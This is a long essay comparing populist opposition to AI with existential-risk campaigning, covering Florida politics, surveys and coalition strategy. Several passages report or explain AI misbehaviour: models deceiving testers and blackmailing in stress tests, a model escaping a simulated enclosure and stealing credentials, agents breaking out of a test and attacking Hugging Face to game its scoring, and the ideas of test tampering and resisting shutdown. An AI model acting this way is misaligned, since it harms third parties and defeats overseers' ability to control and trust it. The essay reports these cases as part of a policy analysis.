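Common Sense Media, a group that advises parents, surveyed 1,060 American teenagers in 2025 and found that 72% had tried an AI companion and 52% used one regularly. Harm is much harder to measure than use. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million of 800 million people, had conversations that showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate does not show whether the chatbot made any of them worse or talked some of them out of suicide.

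Studies of adults have had mixed results. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion. In a four-week trial of nearly 1,000 people by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, the heaviest daily users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, although lonely people may use chatbots more. The lawsuits are good evidence that some products had dangerous faults, but weak evidence about how chatbots affect the typical teenager. Researchers cannot ethically run the experiment that would settle that question.

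Some parents would object even to a safe AI companion, because they want their children to learn friendship from people who can be hurt and who sometimes say no. Parents often make such judgements about upbringing without waiting for the results of a trial. The physicist Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute and spoke at two of Governor DeSantis's meetings on AI, thinks DeSantis understood this objection early. In *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by *Hindustan Times*, Tegmark says that people wanted a productivity tool, "but not their kids having an AI girlfriend".

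### Ron DeSantis and Florida

DeSantis says that technology should enhance human life and not supplant it. News From The States reports his warning of an "age of darkness and deceit" if nobody constrains AI. He also objects to the people in charge. When Sam Altman said in October 2026 that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, DeSantis replied that he did not think Altman had been elected to make that decision. (Altman had been talking about risks such as hacks and scams, and treated a loss of control over AI as a separate and far more serious matter.)

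In December 2025, with Garcia beside him, DeSantis proposed an "AI bill of rights". It would have required parental consent for a child to open a chatbot account, made companies tell customers when they were dealing with AI, and limited state contracts with certain AI suppliers. The state Senate passed it 35–2, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Florida AI Bill of Rights Special Session April 2026* (2026), but Daniel Perez, the Republican Speaker of the state House, who thought the federal government should regulate AI, let the bill die. The Trump administration had contacted Perez about the bill.

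DeSantis added the bill to a special session in April that he had called mainly to redraw the state's congressional districts. *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Perez's explanation that nobody had filed a bill on the subject before the session began. *Florida Senate Again Passes AI Bill of Rights, House Approval Dead* (Costeines, 2026) reports that the Senate passed a refiled version on the first day anyway. *Florida House snubs DeSantis again, punting AI and vaccine bills* (Axios, 2026) attributes the House's refusal to the governor's fading influence in his last year.

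The other half of his plan became law, with rules meant to stop the largest data centres from raising other customers' electricity bills (Turner, *DeSantis signs bill adding regulations for 'hyper-scale' AI data centers*, 2026). Even these passed only after the House rewrote them following talks with the White House, according to Route Fifty's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (2026). The Capitolist's *DeSantis signs legislation imposing regulations on data centers, large power users* (2026) gives the final votes.

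| Florida measure | Main effect | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social-media law, 2024 | No accounts under 14; parental consent at 14 and 15 | Enacted; Florida overturned an injunction against it in 2026 | Hindustan Times |
| Law on sexual deepfakes, 2025 | Platforms must offer a way to get AI-made or altered sexual images removed | Enacted | Hindustan Times |
| AI bill of rights, regular session of 2026 | Parental consent for chatbots, disclosure, contract limits | Senate 35–2; died in the House | AI Law Wiki |
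| AI bill of rights, special session of 2026 | A refiled version of the same bill | Senate 37–1; the House did not take it up | Costeines |
| Data-centre law, 2026 | Protects other customers from power costs; rules on water use and local control | Senate 31–6, House 92–16; signed on 7 May | The Capitolist |

The bill of rights had more support in the Senate than the data-centre law, so its failure is weak evidence of how persuasive the arguments on children were. The House speaker controlled the chamber's agenda and preferred to follow the president. His successor, Sam Garrison, told the House on 17 November that AI might soon improve itself so quickly that humans could no longer understand or control it, and set up a committee on advanced technology. The next regular session starts on 2 March, according to CBS News' *Florida House Speaker warns of AI risks as Legislature opens*, and DeSantis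 will have left office by then.

Florida has gone further in court. In April 2026 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI after reviewing messages between ChatGPT and the man accused of a fatal shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI says ChatGPT was not responsible for the crime. In June Florida became the first state to sue the company and Altman. In September Uthmeier asked a judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors.

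### Where liberty cuts the other way

Hawley and Altman both appeal to freedom but mean different things by it. In 1819 the French writer Benjamin Constant distinguished the ancient liberty of citizens who govern themselves together from the modern liberty of individuals whom the government leaves alone. Hawley means the ancient kind when he says "We rule ourselves, together, as equals", and so does DeSantis when he asks who elected Altman. Altman defended AI by saying it gives people "agency", which is closer to the modern kind. A popular vote to ban AI companions would serve ancient liberty but restrict modern liberty.

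John Stuart Mill held that the state may restrict an adult only to prevent harm to others. This rule supports limits on police use of face searches, since the person searched has not agreed to them. Mill explicitly excluded children, so Florida can require parental consent without violating the rule. The rule counts heavily against banning AI companions for adults, since a widower who talks to a chatbot every evening may be making a mistake but is harming nobody else. Uthmeier's request to halt OpenAI's new models would also affect users in the other 49 states, who have no vote in Florida.

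Protecting children can also restrict adults, because a company cannot identify the children among its users without checking everyone. FSU College of Law's *AI Governance* lists how platforms would check ages without creating new privacy risks among the problems that Florida's legislators had not solved when the AI bill failed. In October 2025 the messaging platform Discord said that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents, many of which people had sent in to prove their age. A year later Florida was suing Discord for failing to protect children, while Uthmeier proposed a bill that would require companies to determine users' ages before minors could download apps.

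One less intrusive method would let a parent set a child's age once on the phone, and apps would receive only the age bracket. That protects privacy better, but it fails when a teenager has a second phone or a parent never changes the settings, and those children may be the ones in most danger.

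## How the existential-risk argument differs from the populist ones

Parents who sue chatbot makers, unions that bargain over scripts and civil libertarians who oppose facial recognition searches all object to things companies and governments already do with AI. Existential-risk campaigners worry mostly about systems that nobody has built yet, which they think would threaten the owners of AI companies as much as anyone else.

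### The argument step by step

The campaigners argue that companies may become able to build superintelligence, and that competition pushes them to keep building even though they do not know how to set its goals reliably or check what those goals are.

Those who expect superhuman systems point partly to the pace of progress so far and partly to the idea that AI could speed up AI research. In 1965, I. J. Good described machines that design better machines. He called the first such machine the last invention people would need to make, provided they could still control it, a condition that *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out. The idea now has supporters inside the industry. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) takes it up, and its co-authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist,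 and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known scientists to warn about AI. Programs that rewrite and test their own code already exist, but they do not show that progress would feed on itself without limit.

Part of the alarm about superhuman systems is that they may not reliably pursue what people want. Developers do not write a model's goals into its code. They train it by rewarding outputs they like, and it learns whatever behaviour earns the reward. An agent rewarded each time a program passes its tests may learn to write good programs or to tamper with the tests, and its makers may not notice the difference. Nick Bostrom adds that almost any goal gives a system reason to stop people from switching it off and to gather money and computing power, because doing so helps it achieve that goal. Testing a system is a weak safeguard,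 since one capable enough to recognise a test can behave well until it ends.

Experiments give some support to this. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* describes Anthropic research in which models deceived people during stress tests and resorted to blackmail in simulated situations. Another model, trained where it could exploit flaws in its reward system, broke out of a simulated enclosure, stole credentials and attacked infrastructure to finish its task. These were controlled tests, and Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, says the risk from today's models is low. He also says researchers have no plan yet for aligning superintelligence with human intentions and are not clearly on track to find one.

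Competition explains why companies continue despite this. Suppose a company believes that the first superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone, whoever builds it. If the company stops alone, a rival builds it a few months later. The risk is still about 10%, and the company has lost its business. Every company that reasons this way will continue, even if they would all prefer that everyone stopped.

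The philosopher Joe Carlsmith put numbers on a version of the argument in 2022. He estimated the chance of each step by 2070, assuming that the steps before it had happened:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable systems that plan and act on goals: 65%.
- Companies and governments have strong incentives to build them: 80%.
- Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that seek power but still look attractive to use: 40%.
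- Some of the systems in use seek power and do enormous damage: 65%.
- The problem grows until humanity permanently loses control: 40%.
- That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe: 95%.

These probabilities multiply to about 5%. Doubling the chance that safe systems are much harder to build, from 40% to 80%, would double the result. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The calculation is useful mainly because two people who disagree can use it to find the step on which they differ.

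### Objections and replies

Apart from the charge that the warnings are marketing, critics object to the argument itself.

Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, she says of scientific claims, "You need to be able to prove or disprove them." Researchers can test parts of the existential-risk argument, such as whether models deceive their testers or whether safety training survives as models improve. Nobody can test the final step without risking the catastrophe. The same difficulty applies to the claim that superintelligence would be safe, so Khlaaf's objection is a good reason to distrust confident predictions on either side.

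Eric Xing, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, doubts that a machine could easily turn a design for a lethal virus into a plague. Making a virus depends on temperature, sequence and environment, and one mistake ruins it. If it were easy, he says, drug design would be easy too. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that an AI system might trick a human scientist into building and releasing the virus. But a scientist tricked into trying could still fail, and Xing's point counts heavily against predictions of sudden extinction.

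This objection is weaker against a loss of control, which might not require a plague. David Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, argues in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that as AI automates more of the economy, "we are handing over more and more power to it."

The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks people will manage AI as they have managed other technologies, by building it gradually and inventing countermeasures. He expects each person's AI assistant to block manipulation by hostile AI, as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of AI is impossible, replies that people can recover from ordinary security failures but not from an existential one. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compares the two men's reasoning and finds that they both regard extinction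 as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

### What AI researchers estimate

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey in September 2026. The group asked researchers to estimate the chance that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because some researchers gave very high figures. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

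The survey question behind the often-quoted 10% chance of extinction also covered a permanent loss of human power. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in six leading journals and conferences in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. They answered in December 2024, long before the alarms of 2026. Researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less.

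Small changes in a question's wording can also shift the answers by decades. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked instead about automating every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2098.

Critics of earlier rounds suspected that people worried about extinction were the most likely to reply. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to an earlier round. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts replies that the 2023 invitation did not mention risk, that 95% of people who answered any question reached the end, and that respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median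 as everyone else. This is a good answer to the charge that worried people dominated the sample, but a weaker answer to Dietterich, because a leading question can influence everyone who reads it.

One known bias would instead lower the estimates. Carl Benedikt Frey's column in The Korea Times reports that researchers educated in Asia gave higher estimates in the new survey than those educated in North America or Europe, and in 2023 people with Asian undergraduate degrees were less likely than average to respond.

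Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, goes further and argues that such figures sound scientific but have no data behind them. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, which he reads as a sign that the field cannot agree on anything. Both are right that the numbers are guesses. But a reader of Hanania's article replied that a 2% chance and a 17% chance of extinction would justify much the same policy, since either is far too high. AI Impacts defends its figures on similar grounds, as rough estimates that still show some people in the field are worried.

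The researchers were also divided on which pace of development would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing a faster one, 29% the existing one and 34% a slower one. Many expected great benefits as well as risks. More were seriously concerned about false information (83%) than about powerful AI with badly set goals (46%), and around 70% were seriously concerned about AI helping authoritarian governments or increasing inequality.

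A newer but much smaller poll had similar results. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026, and nearly 40% wanted the most advanced systems slowed down, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* on the Romanian technology site Playtech. Most saw more danger in how people might use AI than in AI escaping control.

### What the public thinks about extinction

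In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) adds that 63% thought people would probably lose control of it, while 85% of chatbot users found chatbots at least somewhat helpful. The blog raises the question of why so many people believe this yet do so little about it. Perhaps "somewhat likely" is an easy answer to give a pollster, and many respondents mean only that they have heard the worry and cannot rule it out.

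Polls on superintelligence itself come mostly from groups that campaign on the subject. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, and 64% said that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. In a survey by the AI Policy Institute, which wants stricter rules, 83% favoured regulating AI or slowing it down, and 65% wanted American companies to pace themselves even without an agreement with China, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. The 65% figure is surprising because the race with China is the industry's main reason for moving fast. An independent pollster could usefully repeat that question and spell out what the US could lose by falling behind China.

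Some people change their minds when they hear the full argument. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky, spoke at Harvard in March 2026, and the organisers polled the audience before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe among 89 people rose from around 50% to around 70%. Of the 15 who knew a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised theirs and two lowered them. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, and Soares is both the speaker and a co-author of the study, so it shows little more than that his argument can persuade newcomers in a sympathetic room.

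### Five differences between the camps

The harms that populists describe usually fall on some people and benefit others. If a law firm replaces a paralegal with AI, for example, she loses and the partners gain. The catastrophe in the existential-risk argument would have no winners, and nobody could learn from it and do better next time.

The two camps come closest to agreeing on scenarios of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose power without any attack by machines. In the scenario Jan Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025, AI replaces workers, fills the culture with its own output and runs more of the state, until institutions no longer need ordinary people and stop serving them. A trade unionist could agree with most of that. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in these accounts society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition,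 whereas real people resist. The populist backlash is evidence for his objection, though opposition can fail.

Populists blame particular people for acting out of greed or contempt. The existential-risk argument holds even if everyone involved means well, because it depends on a technical problem and a race to build AI. If a government nationalised the AI companies and put admired public servants in charge, many left-wing populists would be satisfied, but Soares and Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would be just as afraid.

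Most existential-risk campaigners accept today's AI tools and have little reason to give up chatbots. A safer chatbot would reassure them, but it would not reassure an AI populist in Sun's sense.

Sharing the gains from AI would help workers a good deal, but it would not address the risk of human extinction. Frey concludes that the countries that built AI must make sure that those it threatens share in its gains, and Merchant's proposals for taxes and public stakes follow the same logic. Hawley and the Pope want something that money cannot provide. For existential-risk campaigners, sharing the gains might even make a halt harder to achieve. If every household received a yearly cheque from AI profits, a politician who proposed a halt would be proposing to cut everyone's income.

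Populist remedies can work piecemeal. The screenwriters' contract, for example, protects screenwriters whether or not any other union has one. But if a single careless developer could cause a catastrophe, a remedy for existential risk has to bind every developer able to build a system that dangerous, including those in China. Existential-risk campaigners therefore tend to want treaties, inspections and control of computing power. These measures give decisions to distant officials and experts, which people who resent elites may not welcome.

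More evidence would help resolve some of these disagreements more than others. Koçak and colleagues used language models to extract arguments from interviews on Lex Fridman's technology podcast, then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs about existential risk, compared with 37% of those about jobs and 26% of those about human relationships. The disputes about extinction and jobs were mostly about forecasts and what causes what, which future events could settle. The dispute about AI companions was much more about values and what counts as a real relationship. The podcast's guests are a narrow group, but the finding is consistent with the objections of parents who would oppose even a safe AI companion.

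### Five policies compared

The table below shows how these differences affect policy. It rates five policies by how far each would serve each camp's aim if governments enforced it. Populists have several aims, so the table names the one each policy serves best. The ratings are judgements about what each policy is designed to do, not how operator rules and data-centre moratoriums have worked in practice.

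| Policy | Preventing extinction or loss of control | Populist aim it serves best | How well it serves that aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pause | High, if all leading developers obey | A public check on the companies' power | Medium |
| Data-centre moratorium | Low | Local control | High |
| Human-operator requirement | None | Keeping jobs | High, for drivers |
| Tax on AI profits | Low | Sharing wealth | Medium |
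| Limits on chatbots for children | None | Protecting human relationships | Medium |

A training pause directly addresses what existential-risk campaigners fear, because it stops developers from building more capable systems while researchers look for ways to control them. They would value it highly only if developers everywhere obeyed. If American companies stopped alone, others would continue, and the pause might gain very little time. Populists would value a pause less. It would block the next stage of a project they never agreed to, but companies could still use existing models to replace staff and monitor employees, and the same people would still own those models.

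A data-centre moratorium rates high on local control because it lets residents refuse a project near their homes, which is what they ask for. It does nothing for workers such as paralegals whose jobs AI might replace. It rates low on preventing extinction because a company refused in one county can build in another, or abroad. A worldwide limit on new data centres would slow the training of large models, but it would be closer to a training pause than to anything a county board can pass.

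A human-operator requirement keeps a licensed person in every self-driving vehicle, however good the software becomes. This protects drivers' jobs about as directly as a law can, although drivers are a small part of the workforce. It gets no rating for preventing extinction because a company can train a superhuman system without operating any vehicles.

A tax on AI profits would take money from the owners and could share it with everyone. It rates medium because it leaves the owners in charge of the technology and because companies are good at moving profits to countries with lower taxes. It would barely slow development, since a company that expects to make $10 billion from a new model would still make $7 billion after a 30% tax, and nothing if it stopped. Its rating on existential risk is low instead of none because the government could spend the revenue on safety research.

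Limits on chatbots for children address the fear that machines will replace human friendship, at the age when many parents fear it most. They rate medium because teenagers can get around age checks and because the limits don't affect lonely adults. They do nothing about extinction, since the systems that worry Hubinger could cause harm inside a company before any child uses them.

Only the training pause rates above low for both camps. Existential-risk campaigners would judge it by whether every developer had stopped, while populists would judge it by who had made the decision and what would happen to the models already in use.

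### The quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety

Researchers had a similar dispute years before populists began opposing AI. "AI ethics" became the usual name for work on bias, surveillance and the treatment of workers, and "AI safety" for work on systems that escape control. More than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause. Some of its sharpest critics were ethics researchers, who said it dwelt on speculation and ignored harms that AI companies were already causing.

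*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes how AI ethics and safety researchers criticized each other. Ethics researchers called the safety camp a wealthy, mostly white and male group that worried about extinction because discrimination was unlikely to affect them. Safety researchers said their critics preferred insults to arguments, and compared fixing today's algorithms with rearranging deckchairs on the *Titanic*. Bristow and colleagues think both pictures are caricatures. The most fundamental difference they found was over how likely people are to lose control of AI, which affects how each side thinks money and attention should be divided. Both sides wanted stronger regulation and thought competition made companies careless.

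Left-wing populists have adopted much of the ethics researchers' case, especially the complaint about corporate power. Conservative populists share the suspicion of the companies but have mostly not adopted the rest of the case, and many regard research on racial bias as part of the liberal outlook they oppose.

Some scholars now reject the division. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against sharply separating catastrophic harms from others, since a system that wrongly sends people to prison is also unsafe. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would probably agree. In repeated rounds of questions, 272 of them rated 24 risks. Even assuming that governments and companies took practical precautions, they gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. Those five included dangerous capabilities, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation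 of power. But a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, so these are not forecasts of extinction.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Ethics researchers and populists both say talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI is hurting now. In 2023 the journal *Nature* told its readers to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI posed risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replied by asking why people should not care about both kinds of risk.

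Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim in three experiments, published in 2025, with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits, and then asked how worried they were about different risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Whichever headlines they saw, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

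This is good evidence that worrying about one danger does not make people worry less about another. But reading a few headlines is different from following the subject for years, and the distraction charge is mainly about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the result does not show what happens to research funding or regulators' attention. Legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited money, so one subject can crowd out another even if voters' concerns stay the same.

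*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found little support for the charge that concern about existential risk crowds out attention to present harms. In policy and public debate, that attention had held steady or grown. But attention to AI as a whole was growing quickly at the time, which makes crowding out hard to detect. Sun's account of safety researchers who dismissed questions about jobs in 2025 suggests there was some neglect within the field. The harm would be clearer if Congress traded away state laws on hiring, surveillance and children for federal rules on catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would not have gone that far.

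### Demands to slow down from inside the companies

Until the summer of 2026, populists could simply answer warnings about extinction by saying that the danger was imaginary, unlike the layoffs. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups that OpenAI invited to investigate, found that some 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored and outwit it. *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, adds that the researchers running the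 test did not know what was happening.

The break-in supports the campaigners' claim that an agent can pursue a harmless-sounding goal by means its makers never intended. It also supports LeCun, since people discovered the failure and could respond to it. The agents were trying to do well in a test and showed no sign of wanting to hurt anyone. The important change for comparing the camps was that a danger once confined to thought experiments had now occurred in a real incident with a victim.

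On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger replied publicly that he too believed AI could kill all humans, and put the chance within a decade at more than 10%. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on controlling AI and a former OpenAI employee, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

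AI company employees called for slower development in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", asking for slower development and for independent outsiders to help evaluate the most advanced models. Sam Altman agreed with him.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, then released video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one in two. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. Palisade admits that it found people through its contacts and that safety staff are over-represented. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

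These insiders have moved closer to the populists on one point, because they now say openly that the companies are behaving recklessly. Coxon's accusation would fit into a speech by Hawley or Sanders. Campaigners also can't distinguish as clearly as before between harmless present tools and dangerous future ones.

The two groups still favor very different remedies. If the leading AI companies agreed among themselves to slow development, existential-risk campaigners would count it as progress, provided outsiders could check it. Populists would see it as a handful of executives deciding another question that affects everyone, and possibly as a cartel, since companies that agree to hold back new products also avoid competing with each other.

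Irving, who shares the fear of extinction, has given populists their best argument against the executives. He thinks the companies exaggerate how much of their problem is coordination, and told Reuters that they could simply stop on their own. If he is right, the race is a weaker excuse than the companies claim, and their executives bear some of the blame.

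## Whether existential-risk campaigners should ally with populists

Existential-risk campaigners have convinced some powerful people but have never drawn large crowds. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came to their Stop the AI Race protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026, according to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an essay in the online publication Transformer. One sign read "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER", which means little to anyone who doesn't know that AI runs on chips called GPUs. Populists have far more supporters, so some campaigners want to ally with them, while others think this would ruin the cause.

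### Leicht's case against a popular movement

The policy researcher Anton Leicht made the fullest case against an alliance in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025. He starts by claiming that nobody yet knows which safety policies will work, and that the useful ones keep changing with the technology. They depend, for example, on how good Chinese models are, and on how much of a model's ability comes from training rather than from the computing power it uses while answering. A movement that had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around rules for every model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, would now be demanding something unworkable. (The FRONTIER Act, introduced ten months after he wrote, has a threshold ten times as high.) A small group of experts can drop a proposal when the facts change, but members of a mass movement tend to see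 that as a betrayal.

Supporters also couldn't see whether they were winning, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Road-safety campaigners, by contrast, can count deaths, so they can shift their campaign from seat belts to speed limits and show their members why. Leicht adds that an apparent victory may be harmful, as when a company stops releasing its most advanced models but keeps using them internally.

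He thinks other causes would then take over the movement. Few people would join because of a technical argument about loss of control, so recruiters would have to appeal to fears about jobs, inequality and the environment, or to dislike of technology companies. Recruits would keep those priorities, which are easier to turn into slogans and laws. Politicians could then satisfy the public's wish for "AI regulation" with measures that did nothing about extinction risk.

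Leicht's last worry is that foundation money could discredit popular opposition to AI. He argues that politicians care about a few thousand activists mainly as a sign of what millions of others feel. If foundations paid to organise the activists, opponents could dismiss them, along with people who would have objected anyway. In his view, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against barring state AI laws because senators believed the opposition was genuine. He notes that PauseAI, the street-protest group, contributed little to that opposition compared with Steve Bannon's side.

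Leicht's example of a successful movement is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different reasons behind one demand. He says its leaders could not transfer that support to another issue, citing the UK Independence Party's poor results after the 2016 referendum. But Nigel Farage, who had led that party, won the 2019 European election in Britain with a new one, and its successor, Reform UK, led national polls in 2025, largely on immigration. So the supporters did move to another issue, though it was one many of them had cared about all along, which is closer to what Leicht fears for AI safety.

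He does not oppose every alliance. He recommends narrow groups that speak for one constituency, such as Encode, which represents young people and has had some success campaigning on AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Similar groups could represent artists on copyright and workers on jobs. If one such group embarrassed itself, the public would not blame the whole field of AI safety.

### The case for a broad coalition

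Supporters of a coalition reply that campaigners have already tried working through experts and officials. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, written in late 2025, credits that approach with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the testing rules in the European Union's AI Act. Trump then rescinded the order, and the EU prepared to weaken and delay the Act.

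Alex McCoy organises the left wing of a coalition for the advocacy group Humans First. He told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI regardless of what safety campaigners do, and that the organised groups that turn up will decide what the laws contain. He argued that persuasion alone will never match the industry's money and influence, so campaigners need allies with power of their own, such as workers, customers and voters. McCoy calls lost jobs, surveillance, data centres and harm to children "symptoms" of the underlying problem, a set of billionaires and executives whom nobody can hold to account.

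By the campaigners' own reasoning, that diagnosis is only partly right, because an accountable developer could also lose control of a superintelligence. McCoy could answer that an accountable developer would at least be easier to stop.

John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, is mainly worried about extinction but wants to "take side roads to get to the destination". He would approach parents worried about their children and residents fighting a data centre, and let them come to worry about extinction on their own. Whether they would do so is the least tested part of the case for an alliance. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that worry about one danger need not reduce worry about another, but nobody has shown that people who join over their electricity bills later call for a treaty on superintelligence.

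The founder of Sapiens First, a new campaign group, argues that the populist movement will grow whether or not safety campaigners like it, so they should try to turn it to good use. The founder says a broad coalition has to be uncomfortable, and cites the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who worked with white supremacists against Vladimir Putin. Navalny's example also shows the risk of this approach, since Amnesty International stopped calling him a prisoner of conscience for several months in 2021 because of his old remarks about migrants.

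Allies who are wrong about the facts are also a problem. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI, told Transformer that passionate people with a bad understanding of the subject would overwhelm the alliance, and gave disputes over data centres' water use as an example. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thinks many specialists underestimate how well the public can understand complex subjects, and says some are rude about it.

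### The case for a single issue

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on an online forum, describes a hypothetical astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She testifies to Congress and sets up an institute to deflect it, but she also posts constantly about housing rules. Even if her views on housing are correct, people who see the posts will start to doubt that she believes in the asteroid.

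The essay distinguishes "load-bearing" politics, which campaigners cannot avoid because it is the purpose of their campaign, from "hobby" politics, which is everything else. Licences, treaties and control of computing power are load-bearing, while the Middle East and immigration are hobby politics. The essay recommends that safety organisations seek champions in both parties and endorse no candidates, except perhaps over AI safety.

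The essay's main evidence is climate change, which became a partisan issue in the United States despite its universal message. Industries that stood to lose from carbon taxes spent heavily to present it as a left-wing cause. According to the essay, activists helped them by taking positions on every other left-wing cause. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US who used to work on environmental policy, also told Transformer that AI must avoid becoming a partisan issue "at all costs".

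This advice concerns how to conduct an alliance, and campaigners who follow it can still share a platform with both Sanders and Bannon. The rule is harder to apply to jobs. A truckers' union might offer to support a ban on superintelligence if safety groups support a law against driverless lorries. The law would do nothing to prevent extinction, so it looks like a hobby, but the union may withdraw its support without it. Coalitions usually depend on such trades, and the essay does not address whether to accept them.

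One reader of the essay thought that safety researchers would have been slower to join AI companies if they had absorbed the left's suspicion of profit. Another replied that much of the left thinks AI is a scam that does not work. Someone who believes that may gladly help block a data centre, but has no reason to want a treaty against AI smarter than people.

### What the joint statements asked for

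Leicht objected that AI safety had no policy goal as ambitious as leaving the EU. The Future of Life Institute proposed one a month later, on 22 October 2025, in a one-sentence call to prohibit superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) lists Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Bannon among the signatories, and notes that Silicon Valley had ignored the institute's 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the signatories were the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures.

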